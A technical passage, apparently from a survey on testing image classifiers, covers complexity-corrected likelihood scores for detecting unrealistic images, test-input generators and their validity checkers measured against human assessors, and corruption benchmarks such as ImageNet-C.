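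Theis argues that probability and typicality are both unsuited to judging realism, because they describe how an image would rank if it had come from $P$, while the tester wants to know whether it came from $P$ or from something else.

Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't help. Alternating heads and tails looks suspicious because a very short description produces the sequence. A tester can't reject it just for having a probability of about $2^{-N}$, because every other sequence is about equally improbable and the same argument would reject them all.

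### Comparing the model with all other explanations

Suppose $P$ is the density of the photographs a tester wants, and $Q$ is the density of one alternative, such as photographs damaged by heavy JPEG compression. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test for a given rate of false alarms rejects an image $x$ when $Q(x)/P(x)$ exceeds a threshold.

Testers rarely know which alternative to expect, so Theis includes all of them. He numbers every probability distribution that a computer program can calculate, gives each a weight $w_n$, which can be larger for shorter programs, and adds them up:

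$$M(x)=\sum_n w_n\,Q_n(x).$$

If a short program outputs $x$, it contributes a lot to this sum. Up to a constant, $-\log_2 M(x)$ is in fact the Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$. The logarithm of the ratio between $M$ and $P$ is what Theis calls the universal critic:

$$U(x)=\log_2\frac{M(x)}{P(x)}=-\log_2P(x)-K(x).$$

A high score means that a short program explains the image much better than $P$ does. If the image came from an alternative $Q_n$, the critic's score is at most $\log_2(1/w_n)$ bits below the score of a test designed for $Q_n$. The critic can therefore detect simple alternatives almost as well as a specialised test.

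False alarms are rare if $P$ is correct. Averaging $2^{U(x)}$ over images from $P$ gives

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{M(x)}{P(x)}\le\sum_x M(x)\le 1,$$

so the chance that a genuine image scores $c$ or more is at most $2^{-c}$. Fewer than one in a million would score 20 bits.

Theis applies the critic to a flat image and to white noise, and the PixelCNN++ code lengths from Serrà and colleagues allow rough estimates of both scores. At 0.25 bits per dimension, a 32 × 32 image of a single colour takes 768 bits under the model. A program needs 24 bits for the colour and perhaps 100 for an instruction to repeat it, so the image's score is more than 600. The image is very probable under the model, but much less probable than its simplicity would justify.

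Encoding static with the model takes $8.22\times3{,}072\approx25{,}250$ bits, while listing the values takes 24,576. The score is again more than 600, minus the length of a short instruction to print the list. Static from a pseudo-random number generator scores far higher, around 25,000, because a tiny program can reproduce it.

A CIFAR-10 photograph takes about 6,800 bits under the model. If the model is accurate, a much shorter program for the photograph is very unlikely to exist, so the score is around zero or below. The score can be far below zero because the program's length includes any knowledge of photographs it uses, while the size of $P$'s network isn't counted.

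Whether the critic accepts an image still depends on $P$. If one in a thousand images from a camera were a single flat colour, for instance because something covers the lens, an accurate model would need only about 34 bits for each one, with 10 to indicate that the image is flat and 24 to specify its colour, so the critic would accept it.

Theis also describes a generator that has memorised real photographs and outputs copies. Each copy looks realistic and should pass, since a short program can't describe the whole collection. The problem appears only when the critic scores several images together. If a test set contains a photograph twice, $P$ assigns 6,800 bits to each copy, but a program can store the photograph once and repeat it. The pair therefore scores roughly 6,800 bits higher than two different photographs would, so a critic that scores whole sets would also detect duplicates.

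Nobody can calculate $U(x)$ exactly, because no program can compute $K(x)$ for every image. Theis offers $U(x)$ as a standard for judging practical methods. It is stricter than human judgement, since it would reject an image for a regularity that no person could see.

### Replacing the shortest program with a compressor

Serrà and colleagues had already tried a practical version. They replaced $K(x)$ with the code length $L(x)$ from an ordinary lossless compressor. With both terms in bits per dimension, their score is

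$$S(x)=\frac{-\log_2P(x)-L(x)}{n}.$$

A high score means that the compressor compresses an image better than the learned model does. For a blank image, both terms are small, so its high probability no longer counts in its favour.

They tested how well the score separates a foreign collection from the training images. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random foreign image gets a more suspicious score than a random training image. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows their results for Glow trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor, and includes a simple typicality rule that measures how far each image's log-probability is from the average.

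| Foreign images | Low probability | Distance from average | Complexity-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single colour | 0.024 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| MNIST digits | 0.001 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.689 | 0.931 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.736 |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 0.663 | 0.585 | 0.716 |
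| Static | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The typicality rule handles very simple images well but does slightly worse than guessing on faces. The corrected score matches or beats the other two on every collection in the table. Theis sees this as support for the universal critic, with the compressor approximating Kolmogorov complexity.

The results are weaker where the foreign images look most like the training set. With PixelCNN++ in place of Glow, the corrected score reached only 0.535 on CIFAR-100 and 0.589 on Tiny ImageNet, where probability alone did better at 0.642. Some of this is expected because both datasets share some kinds of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10. But it also means the score is better at detecting a different kind of picture than at detecting unusual photographs.

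Comparing with training images also makes the method look better than it is. New photographs from CIFAR-10, which should be indistinguishable from the training images, scored 0.618 with Glow. Part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 may therefore reflect whether the model had seen an image before. A tester should set the threshold using photographs from the right source that were not used for training.

The choice of compressor can greatly affect detection. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the AUROC for detecting MNIST digits was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. For distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, JPEG2000 did best, with 0.974, and PNG got 0.787. Using a smaller Glow model reduced the AUROC for house numbers from 0.950 to 0.765.

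The theory offers less protection here than one might hope. With a decompressor of $d$ bits, the upper limit on $K(x)$ from the previous section gives

$$U(x)\ge n\,S(x)-d .$$

A large enough positive $S(x)$ would therefore prove that the image is unrealistic under $P$. But an image decompression program can easily be larger than a 32 × 32 picture, which has only 24,576 bits uncompressed, and then the inequality proves nothing about a single image. For pictures this small, the evidence for the score is its detection results. A low score doesn't prove that an image of any size is realistic, because a better compressor might find a pattern that this one missed.

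These experiments used small images and models from 2017 and 2018. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applies the correction to diffusion models and reports results comparable to those of the best methods based on generative models. Guth and colleagues warn that using the probabilities from such models to detect out-of-distribution images may be unreliable, because training on photographs does not control the probabilities a model assigns to images far from any photograph.

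### How much natural images differ in probability

A single cut-off on probability would be easier to defend if photographs all had about the same log-probability, as simple models of images predict. Suppose each of the 4,096 pixels in a small greyscale picture contributed independently to the code length, with a standard deviation of 2 bits. The total would have a standard deviation of only $2\sqrt{4{,}096}=128$ bits, and the two most extreme of 50,000 pictures would differ by about 1,100 bits.

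Guth and colleagues calculated the log-probabilities of 50,000 greyscale ImageNet photographs and found nothing like this concentration. The most and least probable differed by a factor of about $10^{14{,}000}$, or nearly 47,000 bits. (This is more than the 32,768 bits of an uncompressed picture because it compares densities, which have no upper limit.)

The most probable photographs showed small objects on a blank, often white background, and the least probable were filled with dense, detailed texture. Changing a picture's brightness had little effect on its probability, but raising its contrast lowered it.

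Both kinds turn up in the same collection because there are far more possible textured pictures. The share of photographs at a given density is that density multiplied by the volume of pixel space at that level, so a difference in volume must nearly cancel the factor of $10^{14{,}000}$ in density. The same thing happens with the foliage and sky in the example above, but on a much smaller scale.

To check that these values did not depend on particular training images, Guth and colleagues trained two models on separate halves of the data. When each half contained 100,000 images, the two models gave almost the same probability to every picture. They could still share a bias, since nobody knows the true probabilities, but memorised photographs can't explain the spread in values.

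A minimum probability would thus remove photographs according to their content. If it were high enough to exclude many unrealistic images, it would also remove photographs of gravel, foliage and crowded scenes, so a road-sign classifier would rarely be tested on a sign in front of a hedge. A maximum probability would exclude blank images, but also product photographs on white backgrounds. The distribution also has a long tail on the high-probability side, so a band extending equally far above and below the average would exclude more plain pictures than textured ones.

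A band wide enough to keep nearly all photographs would do little to exclude other images. For example, the single red pixel that fools the door model might add a few dozen bits to a picture's code length, which is far too few to notice when ordinary photographs differ by thousands of bits.

The complexity correction partly solves this problem. The condition $S(x)\le\tau$ is the same as

$$-\log_2P(x)\le L(x)+n\tau ,$$

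which allows a hedge more bits than a blank wall. The cut-off then moves with the image, though only as accurately as the compressor measures its detail.

### Local dimensionality and the manifold hypothesis

If natural images lie near a smooth surface (the manifold hypothesis), a tester could judge an image's realism by its distance from that surface. This works best if the surface has similar properties everywhere.

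Guth and colleagues tested this by adding noise to a photograph and measuring how much of it the best possible denoiser would leave behind. Suppose the photographs near $x$ form a flat surface with $k$ directions. The denoiser can remove noise that points off the surface, but it can't distinguish noise along the surface from a real difference between photographs. With noise of variance $t$ in every direction, the remaining squared error is about $kt$. They therefore define the effective dimensionality as

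$$d_{\text{eff}}(x,t)=\frac1t\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-\hat x(y)\rVert^2\big],$$

where $y$ is the noisy image and $\hat x(y)$ is the denoiser's estimate of the original.

The dimensionality of the greyscale pictures can range from 0 to 4,096. It depended on the amount of noise, as expected, because any collection of images looks like a single point from far enough away. But it also varied widely between photographs at the same noise level. Nearly the whole range of dimensionalities occurred for noise variances between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-2}$. A variance of $10^{-2}$ corresponds to a standard deviation of about 26 of the 256 brightness steps. Results near $10^{-9}$ are less informative, because rounding to whole brightness steps already limits the resolution to a variance of about $10^{-5}$.

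Highly probable photographs had few effective dimensions even at small scales, while textured ones had nearly all 4,096 even at fairly large scales. A picture of a small object on a white background can change in only a few ways and remain plausible, but almost any small change to a picture of gravel produces another plausible picture.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that natural images lie on a single thin surface of fixed dimension, though they don't show that natural images fill pixel space. Distance from a surface may be a useful measure for the plain picture but nearly meaningless for the gravel. This also matters for validity checkers based on autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image into fewer numbers and then rebuild it.

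The assumption that adversarial examples lie off the surface of natural images also becomes doubtful. If a textured photograph can change slightly in nearly any direction and remain plausible, some of the changes that fool a classifier could well leave the photograph plausible. Guth and colleagues did not test this, and the result may differ between classifiers.

### Using the scores in a test set

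Learned densities are still mostly a research tool. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) extends the method of Guth and colleagues to repairing blurred or incomplete images. It uses the probabilities to guide the repair rather than to judge realism, and its largest training images are 192 × 192 pixels. With a model trained at that size, a tester would have to shrink or crop most photographs before scoring them, and could lose the details that make an image implausible.

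Serrà and colleagues suggest several uses for their score, including ranking new images so that people can check the most suspicious ones. For building a test set, this is safer than automatic removal because a reviewer can discard a corrupted file but keep a rare photograph of a snow-covered sign, even if both have the same score.

If there are too many images to review, the tester can choose the threshold from a fresh sample of deployment images, for example so that the filter removes 1% of them. The overall loss is then small, but most of the removed images may come from one group. If night-time pictures make up 5% of the sample and 80% of the removed images, the filter removes 16% of night-time pictures and only about 0.2% of the others. The tester should therefore check the removal rate separately for night, dense texture and any other condition that could affect the classifier.

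## Generating test images and checking that they are valid

A tester who wants pictures of snow-covered stop signs may have only a handful of photographs, and filtering cannot add more. The tester can instead generate images with programs that software engineers call test input generators. Most of these programs search for images that the model gets wrong. They start from a seed, an image that the model classifies correctly, and alter it until the model's classification changes. Nobody has labelled the new image, so the generator reuses the seed's label. The model has therefore made a real error only if the new image is valid and people would still give it that label.

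Test generators can change a seed image's pixels, the internal numbers that a generative model turns into an image, or a structured description that a program renders.

### Changing the pixels of a seed

DeepXplore, an early generator, covers a small patch of the image with random pixels, changes the brightness of random squares, or makes the whole image lighter or darker. DLFuzz adds faint noise. Both select changes that push the model towards an error and raise its neuron coverage, the share of its neurons that at least one test image activates above a set level.

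This method only produces images close to the seeds. Changing the brightness of a photo of a street in summer will not produce the same street in winter. Even a long list of failures may also come from only a few seeds. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared three rules for deciding which image to alter next. With the rule from an older tool, TensorFuzz, only 7% of the available seeds led to any errors. The figure was 65% for a second older rule and 78% for FuzzInsight's own rule, which limits how often the program can alter versions of the same seed.

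Strong changes can also destroy an image's content. DeepXplore's lighting changes turned some seeds almost completely white or black. The pixel generators that Riccio and Tonella tested either set no limit on changes or limited only each step, so small steps could add up to a large change. Riccio and Tonella suggest limiting the total distance from the seed.

Vekariya and colleagues avoid such a limit because it would exclude fog, rain and motion blur, which can alter many pixels. They count an altered image as a "corner case" whenever the network misclassifies it, even if the fog is too thick for anyone to read the sign. Retraining on these images raised accuracy on unseen images of the same kind by an average of 77.5 percentage points. This gain doesn't show that the images were readable, since a network may learn to label some pictures that people can't.

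### Searching a generative model

Many generative models turn a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Similar vectors usually give similar pictures, so a program can search for a vector whose picture the classifier mislabels. The latent space, the set of all such vectors, is often much smaller than pixel space. In one setup, 16,384 numbers describe a photograph with 150,528 colour values.

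Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, use a search that resembles selective breeding. The program makes 25 slightly different copies of a seed's latent vector, draws a picture from each and calculates

$$F(x)=c_{\text{expected}}(x)-\max_{i\neq\text{expected}}c_i(x),$$

where $c_i(x)$ is the classifier's confidence that picture $x$ belongs to class $i$. A negative value means that the classifier prefers another class. The program keeps the ten vectors with the lowest values, joins parts of them into new vectors, and adds random noise:

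$$z' = z+\delta\,\epsilon .$$

Here $z$ is the latent vector, $\epsilon$ is bell-shaped noise, and $\delta$ is the step size, which doubles after each round without improvement. The search ends at the first error or after 250 rounds.

One step in latent space can change an object's pose, colour and background together, so the resulting images can differ far more from existing photographs than images with altered pixels do. But a generator can only produce what it has learned, so one trained on summer streets is unlikely to produce convincing snow.

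Some latent vectors produce a jumble of parts rather than an object, especially if they lie outside the range used to train the generative model. Feature Perturbations, which alters the output of the generative model's first layers, keeps its values within that range, but Sinvad, a test generator that changes one latent number at a time, does not.

A generated image may also no longer match its original label. A path through latent space from a handwritten 5 to a 6 passes through shapes that people could read either way, and then through clear 6s. A good classifier changes its answer at about the same point as people do. The search stops there and reports an error, although the classifier may have correctly recognised a 6.

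### Editing a description and rendering it

DeepJanus converts a handwritten digit into a vector drawing, moves the points that control its curves, and renders the result as pixels. Every image still consists of pen strokes on a black background, so most edits give another plausible digit. A tester can similarly edit the road or the weather in a driving simulator and render a new scene. The simulator's record of which sign it placed may also supply the label, but the simulator must check that the sign is visible.

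Images generated from a description lose whatever the description leaves out. When Riccio and Tonella used DeepJanus on photographs of house numbers, it kept the outlines of the digits but turned the pictures black and white. They found no workable description for ImageNet photographs. A simulator avoids some of these problems, but it takes far more work to build, and a model's errors on simulated scenes may not recur in physical ones.

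### How automatic checkers work

Checking thousands of images by hand is slow, so researchers have built automatic validity checkers. The two best known use a variational autoencoder, which rebuilds each image from a latent vector. Researchers train it on the same images as the classifier, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

SelfOracle, originally designed for self-driving cars, measures the difference between the image $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat x$:

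$$E(x)=\frac1n\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 ,$$

with $n$ the number of pixel values. To set the threshold $\theta$, it fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to the errors on the training images and picks the point at which

$$\Pr[E(x)>\theta]=\alpha .$$

The tester chooses $\alpha$, the share of ordinary images that the checker may wrongly reject. This requires no examples of invalid images.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, use a different score. Their autoencoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$ for each pixel value, and the score is the probability of the original image under these bell curves. For a single latent vector $z$, its logarithm is

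$$\log p(x\mid z)=-\sum_i\left[\frac{(x_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}+\log\sigma_i+\tfrac12\log 2\pi\right].$$

To set the threshold, they need an anomaly set, a second dataset with the same image size but different classes. They try many thresholds and keep the one with the highest F-measure,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of accepted images that come from the task's own dataset, and $R$ is the share of the task's images that the checker accepts. For handwritten digits, the anomaly set is a collection of clothing pictures. The resulting threshold is good at separating digits from shoes, but a tester needs to separate readable digits from ruined ones.

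Dola and colleagues applied their checker to images from three generators, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. On average it rejected 42% of the images, and in the worst case it rejected every image a generator produced.

The rejected images also inflated neuron coverage. In a digit classifier with 52 neurons, the first 100 accepted images from DeepXplore activated 69.2% of the neurons, and adding 100 rejected ones raised this to 80.8%. Testers who treat coverage as a sign of thoroughness would therefore have a reason to add invalid images. Dola and colleagues responded by building the score into the generators, so that they search for errors among images to which the autoencoder assigns high probability.

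But the 42% is the autoencoder's verdict. Whether people would reject the same images is a separate question, which Riccio and Tonella tested.

### Comparing the checkers with people

Riccio and Tonella ran five generators on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and ImageNet. Each generator made 100 images for each digit dataset, all from seeds showing a 5. All except DeepJanus also made 20 images for ImageNet, all from seeds showing pizza. Every image caused an apparent error in the classifier under test.

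Riccio and Tonella ran all the images through two checkers, SelfOracle and one by Dola and colleagues. They also recruited 220 people through Mechanical Turk, so that two assessors saw each image. Assessors chose a digit or answered that the picture did not show a handwritten digit or house number. For ImageNet, they could choose "pizza", the object the classifier had named, another real-world object, or no real-world object. Riccio and Tonella dropped images on which the two assessors disagreed about validity.

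In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of the remaining images that people found valid. The second is the share of those valid images that kept the seed's label.

| Generator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (pixels) | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz (pixels) | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad (latent space) | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
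| Feature Perturbations (latent space) | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus (description) | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not run |

The automatic checkers accepted an average of 84% of the generated images across the three datasets, with each dataset weighted equally. They accepted all of the ImageNet images and an average of about 76% for the two digit datasets.

The checkers agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella describe as a good match, but their detailed counts are much less encouraging. Across all three datasets, both human assessors rejected the same 95 images. Dola and colleagues' checker detected 40 of these and SelfOracle detected 29. Most of these were DeepJanus's house numbers, where the checkers rejected almost every image, including 46 that people recognised. Of the 65 invalid images from the other generators, Dola and colleagues' checker detected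 ten and SelfOracle none.

So the 78% mainly reflects how many of the images were valid. If people accept 90% of the images in a set, a checker that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time.

This happened on ImageNet, where both checkers accepted all 80 images and so reached 87% agreement without rejecting any. The clearest example is Sinvad's 20 pizza images. The two assessors agreed on only 10 of them and found 6 of those valid, which gives the 60% in the table. With ten images, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, and all ten came from one class. The sample is far too small to estimate how often Sinvad fails on ImageNet, but it is enough to show that both checkers can accept images that people reject.

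On handwritten digits, Dola and colleagues' checker also made the opposite mistake, rejecting 59 of the 99 DLFuzz images that people accepted. For DeepXplore, it rejected 65 of the 75 images that people accepted, and it accepted all 18 that people rejected. Some of the 42% that the checker rejected in Dola and colleagues' own study were therefore probably readable.

House numbers had the worst label problems, with only 38% of the valid images keeping their label on average. In one set, Sinvad made 100 images with the seed label 5 that the classifier appeared to get wrong. The assessors agreed on the validity of 74, found 67 of those valid, and read just six as a 5. Most of the others were convincing house numbers that showed some other digit, such as a clear 1. A tester who trusted the seed label would have reported all 100 images as errors, when the assessors' readings supported only six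 of them.

### Why likeness to the training data is not validity

An autoencoder learns to rebuild small features such as edges, textures and patches of colour. ImageNet contains so many of these that a network trained on it can rebuild almost any picture, even a mix of cheese, fur and table edges that forms no object. CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, served as the anomaly set for ImageNet, but faces share many of the same low-level features. Their scores overlapped heavily with those of ImageNet photographs, which left no good place for a threshold.

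MNIST has the opposite problem. Every training image has a completely black background, so a faint grey haze counts as a major departure from the training data even though people barely notice it. DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers failed for a similar reason. Many were legible, but they looked nothing like the colour photographs in the training set.

In both cases the checker measures how closely an image resembles its training set, while validity depends on whether people can recognise the image. The checker also does not use the label, so a seed that has changed from a 5 into a clear 1 still looks realistic, because the training set contains thousands of 1s.

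Riccio and Tonella recommend also training validity checkers on slightly noisy images and adding information about meaning, possibly from people. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes another approach, combining a generative model with measures of perceptual quality. This may remove poor-quality images, but a clear image of a 1 labelled as a 5 would still be invalid.

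### Why better models produce more false errors

Generators keep the images where the classifier's prediction differs from the seed image's label. These are disproportionately images whose true label has changed, so changed labels matter more than they would if generators kept a random sample.

Let $p$ be the share of altered images that have acquired a new label, and let $e$ be the classifier's error rate on the images that kept their old one. Suppose the classifier recognises all the new labels correctly. It then appears to be wrong on each of those images, and the share of apparent errors that are genuine is

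$$\frac{(1-p)\,e}{(1-p)\,e+p}.$$

If 2% of the images change their label and the classifier errs on 10% of the rest, 83% of the apparent errors are genuine. If the classifier's error rate falls to 1%, only 33% are genuine. For the same reason, wrong labels in collected test sets matter more for better models.

In an earlier study, Riccio and Tonella found that images that caused errors were more likely to be invalid when the classifier under test was good. The classifiers in the 2022 study are small or old by current standards, so running the same generators on a current model would probably produce a larger share of false errors.

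### Diffusion models

Maryam and colleagues extended this kind of study to diffusion models, using the search described above. They compared three types of generator:

- variational autoencoders, which also produce new images if one feeds them new latent vectors
- GANs, in which a generator learns to fool a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones
- Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that draws from a written prompt, which they trained further on each dataset.

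Each generator got 100 starting vectors per task. If the classifier recognised the first picture correctly, the program searched for an error. Two assessors then labelled each resulting image, and 364 people took part in total. For the larger of two step sizes, the table shows how many apparent errors both assessors judged to be valid images that still had the expected label.

| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Stable Diffusion |
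|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Stable Diffusion did best on photographs of objects. All 73 of its pizzas were valid, and 63 still showed pizza. With house numbers, people found only 22 of 95 images valid, and four had the right digit. Maryam and colleagues suggest that small, simple pictures don't suit the diffusion process. (They also report that Stable Diffusion kept up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but their counts of 37 and 5 give a factor of about seven.)

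These validity rates are calculated more strictly than Riccio and Tonella's, because images the assessors disagreed on stay in the total and lower the generator's rate. The two sets of percentages are therefore not comparable.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps reduce validity or change more labels overall. House numbers generated by Stable Diffusion seem to be an exception. The larger step raised the number of apparent errors from 66 to 95, but the number that people confirmed fell from 15 to 4, so a tester who compared step sizes by apparent errors alone would have picked the worse one.

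The diffusion model is also slow. It took about 1.9 seconds to generate a CIFAR-10 image, and the search needed an average of 14 rounds of 25 images, so finding an apparent error took roughly 11 minutes of generation time. The GAN needed about one second. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is several generations old, and newer image models may keep labels better, but they need the same check.

### Staying close to the average image

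Another way to get more valid images is to restrict the latent vectors. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested this with StyleGAN2, a GAN that first converts its random input into a more orderly latent vector $w$. They moved each vector towards the average vector $\bar w$:

$$w'=\bar w+\psi\,(w-\bar w).$$

Setting $\psi=1$ changes nothing, and lower values give more typical images with less variety. On handwritten digits, people accepted 11 of 25 images at $\psi=1$, 20 at $\psi=0.6$ and 17 at $\psi=0.5$. On CIFAR-10, the share of images accepted rose from 52% to 68% at $\psi=0.6$. With only 25 images per setting, the improvement on digits from 11 to 20 is probably real, but the difference between 20 and 17 could easily be due to chance.

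However, the accepted images became less varied. On handwritten digits, a standard measure of how different they look from each other fell from 0.194 to 0.152 at $\psi=0.6$. Restricting the generator in this way can hide failures on unusual images, just as a filter can.

An adaptive version lowers $\psi$ for each image only as far as necessary. It produced 15 accepted digits from 161 starting vectors, while a fixed $\psi$ of 0.6 produced 20 from 455. The adaptive version's accepted images were also more varied (0.252).

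Two assessors labelled the images without knowing how each one had been made. However, they saw the expected class and answered only whether the image was a valid example of it. A "no" could mean that the image was unreadable or that it was a clear 6 where the assessors expected a 5, so the results can't separate invalid images from changed labels. Knowing the expected class may also have made the assessors more willing to see it in the image.

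### Changing one feature at a time

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) deals with labels more directly. Its tool, Detect, also uses StyleGAN2 but changes one internal value at a time, which often affects one visible feature, such as a person's eyebrows or the lighting. Detect searches for changes that greatly reduce the classifier's score for its answer.

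Whether that is a fault depends on the feature. A classifier that detects glasses should respond when the glasses disappear, but not when the eyebrows change. Detect gives the original image, the altered version and a map of their differences to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures. The vision-language model judges whether the change affects the task, and a majority vote over several examples decides whether the feature is relevant. If it is, the vision-language model labels the new image; otherwise the image keeps its old label.

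Chen and colleagues compared two glasses classifiers that were both more than 99% accurate. Detect found 68 relevant and 36 irrelevant features that influenced the first classifier, and 39 relevant and 56 irrelevant features that influenced the second. The second classifier seems to depend more on irrelevant clues such as face width and lighting, which can't be seen from its accuracy.

All of this depends on the vision-language model's judgement. If it misses that an edit has removed a pair of thin-rimmed glasses, the tested model's correct answer of "no glasses" counts as an error. Chen and colleagues compared the judgements of eight such models with answers from 69 people, after discarding 22 submissions that failed attention checks. Most of the models came close to the level of human agreement when labelling images, but it was harder to judge whether a feature was relevant.

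Those comparisons test labels and relevance, not whether people find each face recognisable. Some of the later results also depend on the same automatic labels. After further training on generated images, one glasses classifier improved from 93.5% to 100% on generated images it had not seen. The vision-language model helped label both the training and test images, so if it makes consistent mistakes, the classifier could score 100% by learning them.

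### Test sets from text-to-image models

A tester can also skip the seed and describe the desired image in words. *ImageNet-D* (2024), a test set for object recognition, uses Stable Diffusion this way. It presents generation as a cheaper alternative to staged photographs like ObjectNet's. A prompt can place an object on almost any background, including ones that would be hard to stage. *ImageNet-D* aims to find realistic images that make vision models fail, and its examples include errors by CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text.

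The images also look better than those in earlier synthetic test sets, some of which pasted objects onto new backgrounds or added blur and noise. But a good-looking image can still have the wrong label, because the label comes from the prompt and a text-to-image model doesn't always draw what the prompt asks for. A request for a bench in a swimming pool might produce a convincing pool without a bench. If the tester then keeps only the images that several classifiers get wrong, the ones without a bench are especially likely to remain, for the same reason as in the formula above.

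In the search by Maryam and colleagues, the prompts named the class, but assessors still saw a teddy bear in only 46 of the 82 valid teddy bear images. Plain prompting should do better, because that search was looking for errors. But a tester who then keeps only the images the model gets wrong loses part of that advantage, and needs people to label at least those images.

Images generated from prompts also don't reflect how often scenes occur in the real world. If a tester requests every object on every background, a bench in a pool becomes as common as a bench in a park. As with ObjectNet, overall accuracy therefore doesn't estimate the model's accuracy in use.

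### A procedure for checking generated images

Assessors should label the images without knowing the seed, the prompt, the expected label, the classifier's answer or the generator. The question should be "What does this show?", since "Is this a 5?" suggests an answer. For a task with ten classes, the form can list them all. For ImageNet, it can list the expected class and the classes that the classifier most often confuses with it, in random order, plus an "another object" option.

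The form also needs an explicit "invalid" option, such as "no recognisable object". Without one, people have to guess a label, and the tester will count a smudge as a 3. Mixing in unaltered images from the original dataset gives a baseline. House numbers are often blurry even in the original photographs, so if people can read only 90% of those and also 90% of the generated images, the generator has not made the numbers harder to read.

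Attention checks remove people who click at random. Riccio and Tonella put one image with an obvious answer in every survey and accepted a response only if the person got that image right. They also accepted only people with an approval rate above 95% on earlier tasks, as did Maryam and colleagues.

At least two people should see each image, and the tester should report how often they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading if nearly everything is valid. Two people who each mark 95% of the images valid at random will agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

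$$\kappa=\frac{a-a_0}{1-a_0},$$

where $a$ is the observed agreement and $a_0$ is the agreement expected by chance. In this example, a raw agreement of 90.5% gives a kappa of zero.

Disputed images should go to a third person or be reported as a separate group, because dropping them can hide how uncertain the validity rate is. For Sinvad's pizza images, the 60% validity rate excludes the ten disputed images, which are half the total. The rate would be 30% if all ten were counted as invalid and 80% if all ten were counted as valid.

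Testers need to report the rates of validity and label preservation separately because the fixes for low rates differ. If many images are invalid, the tester can make smaller changes or restrict the latent vectors. If the images are valid but their labels have changed, they may still be useful once the tester replaces the seed's label with the one people chose. Many of the classifier's apparent errors on Sinvad's house numbers might become correct answers when scored against the new labels.

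## Whether failures on altered images predict failures on new photographs

Altering a photograph with a program is easy, and a mild change leaves its label correct. With 75 kinds of alteration, a tester can turn 1,000 labelled photographs into 75,000 test images without collecting another label. These images help predict ordinary errors only if models that do badly on them also do badly on new, unaltered photographs. The main empirical argument for testing only on natural images is that they often don't. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers from 2021 or earlier, so the relations between the tests matter more now than the scores.

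### Corruptions and small changes

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. They used three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression).

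Some corruptions make images much harder to recognise than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}(f)$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f)=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})} .$$

The main score averages a model's error over the 15 corruptions. A second version first subtracts the model's error on clean photographs, to measure how much worse the model gets on corrupted ones.

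The two versions can give very different scores. Suppose a newer model errs on 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% of foggy images as the fog thickens, and AlexNet errs on 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The newer model's corruption error is 250/350, or 71%. But if the clean errors are 24% and 44%, both models have lost 130 points in total, so the relative score is 100%. The newer model is more accurate in fog only because it was more accurate to begin with. Hendrycks and Dietterich found roughly this pattern in real networks. ResNet-50's corruption error was 76.7%, much better than AlexNet's, but relative robustness had barely changed between the two.

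Ideally, the average would weight each corruption by how often it occurs in use. ImageNet-C weights them all equally, so frost on the lens counts as much as a badly focused picture. It also leaves out some common problems, including hidden objects, shifts and rotations, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out.

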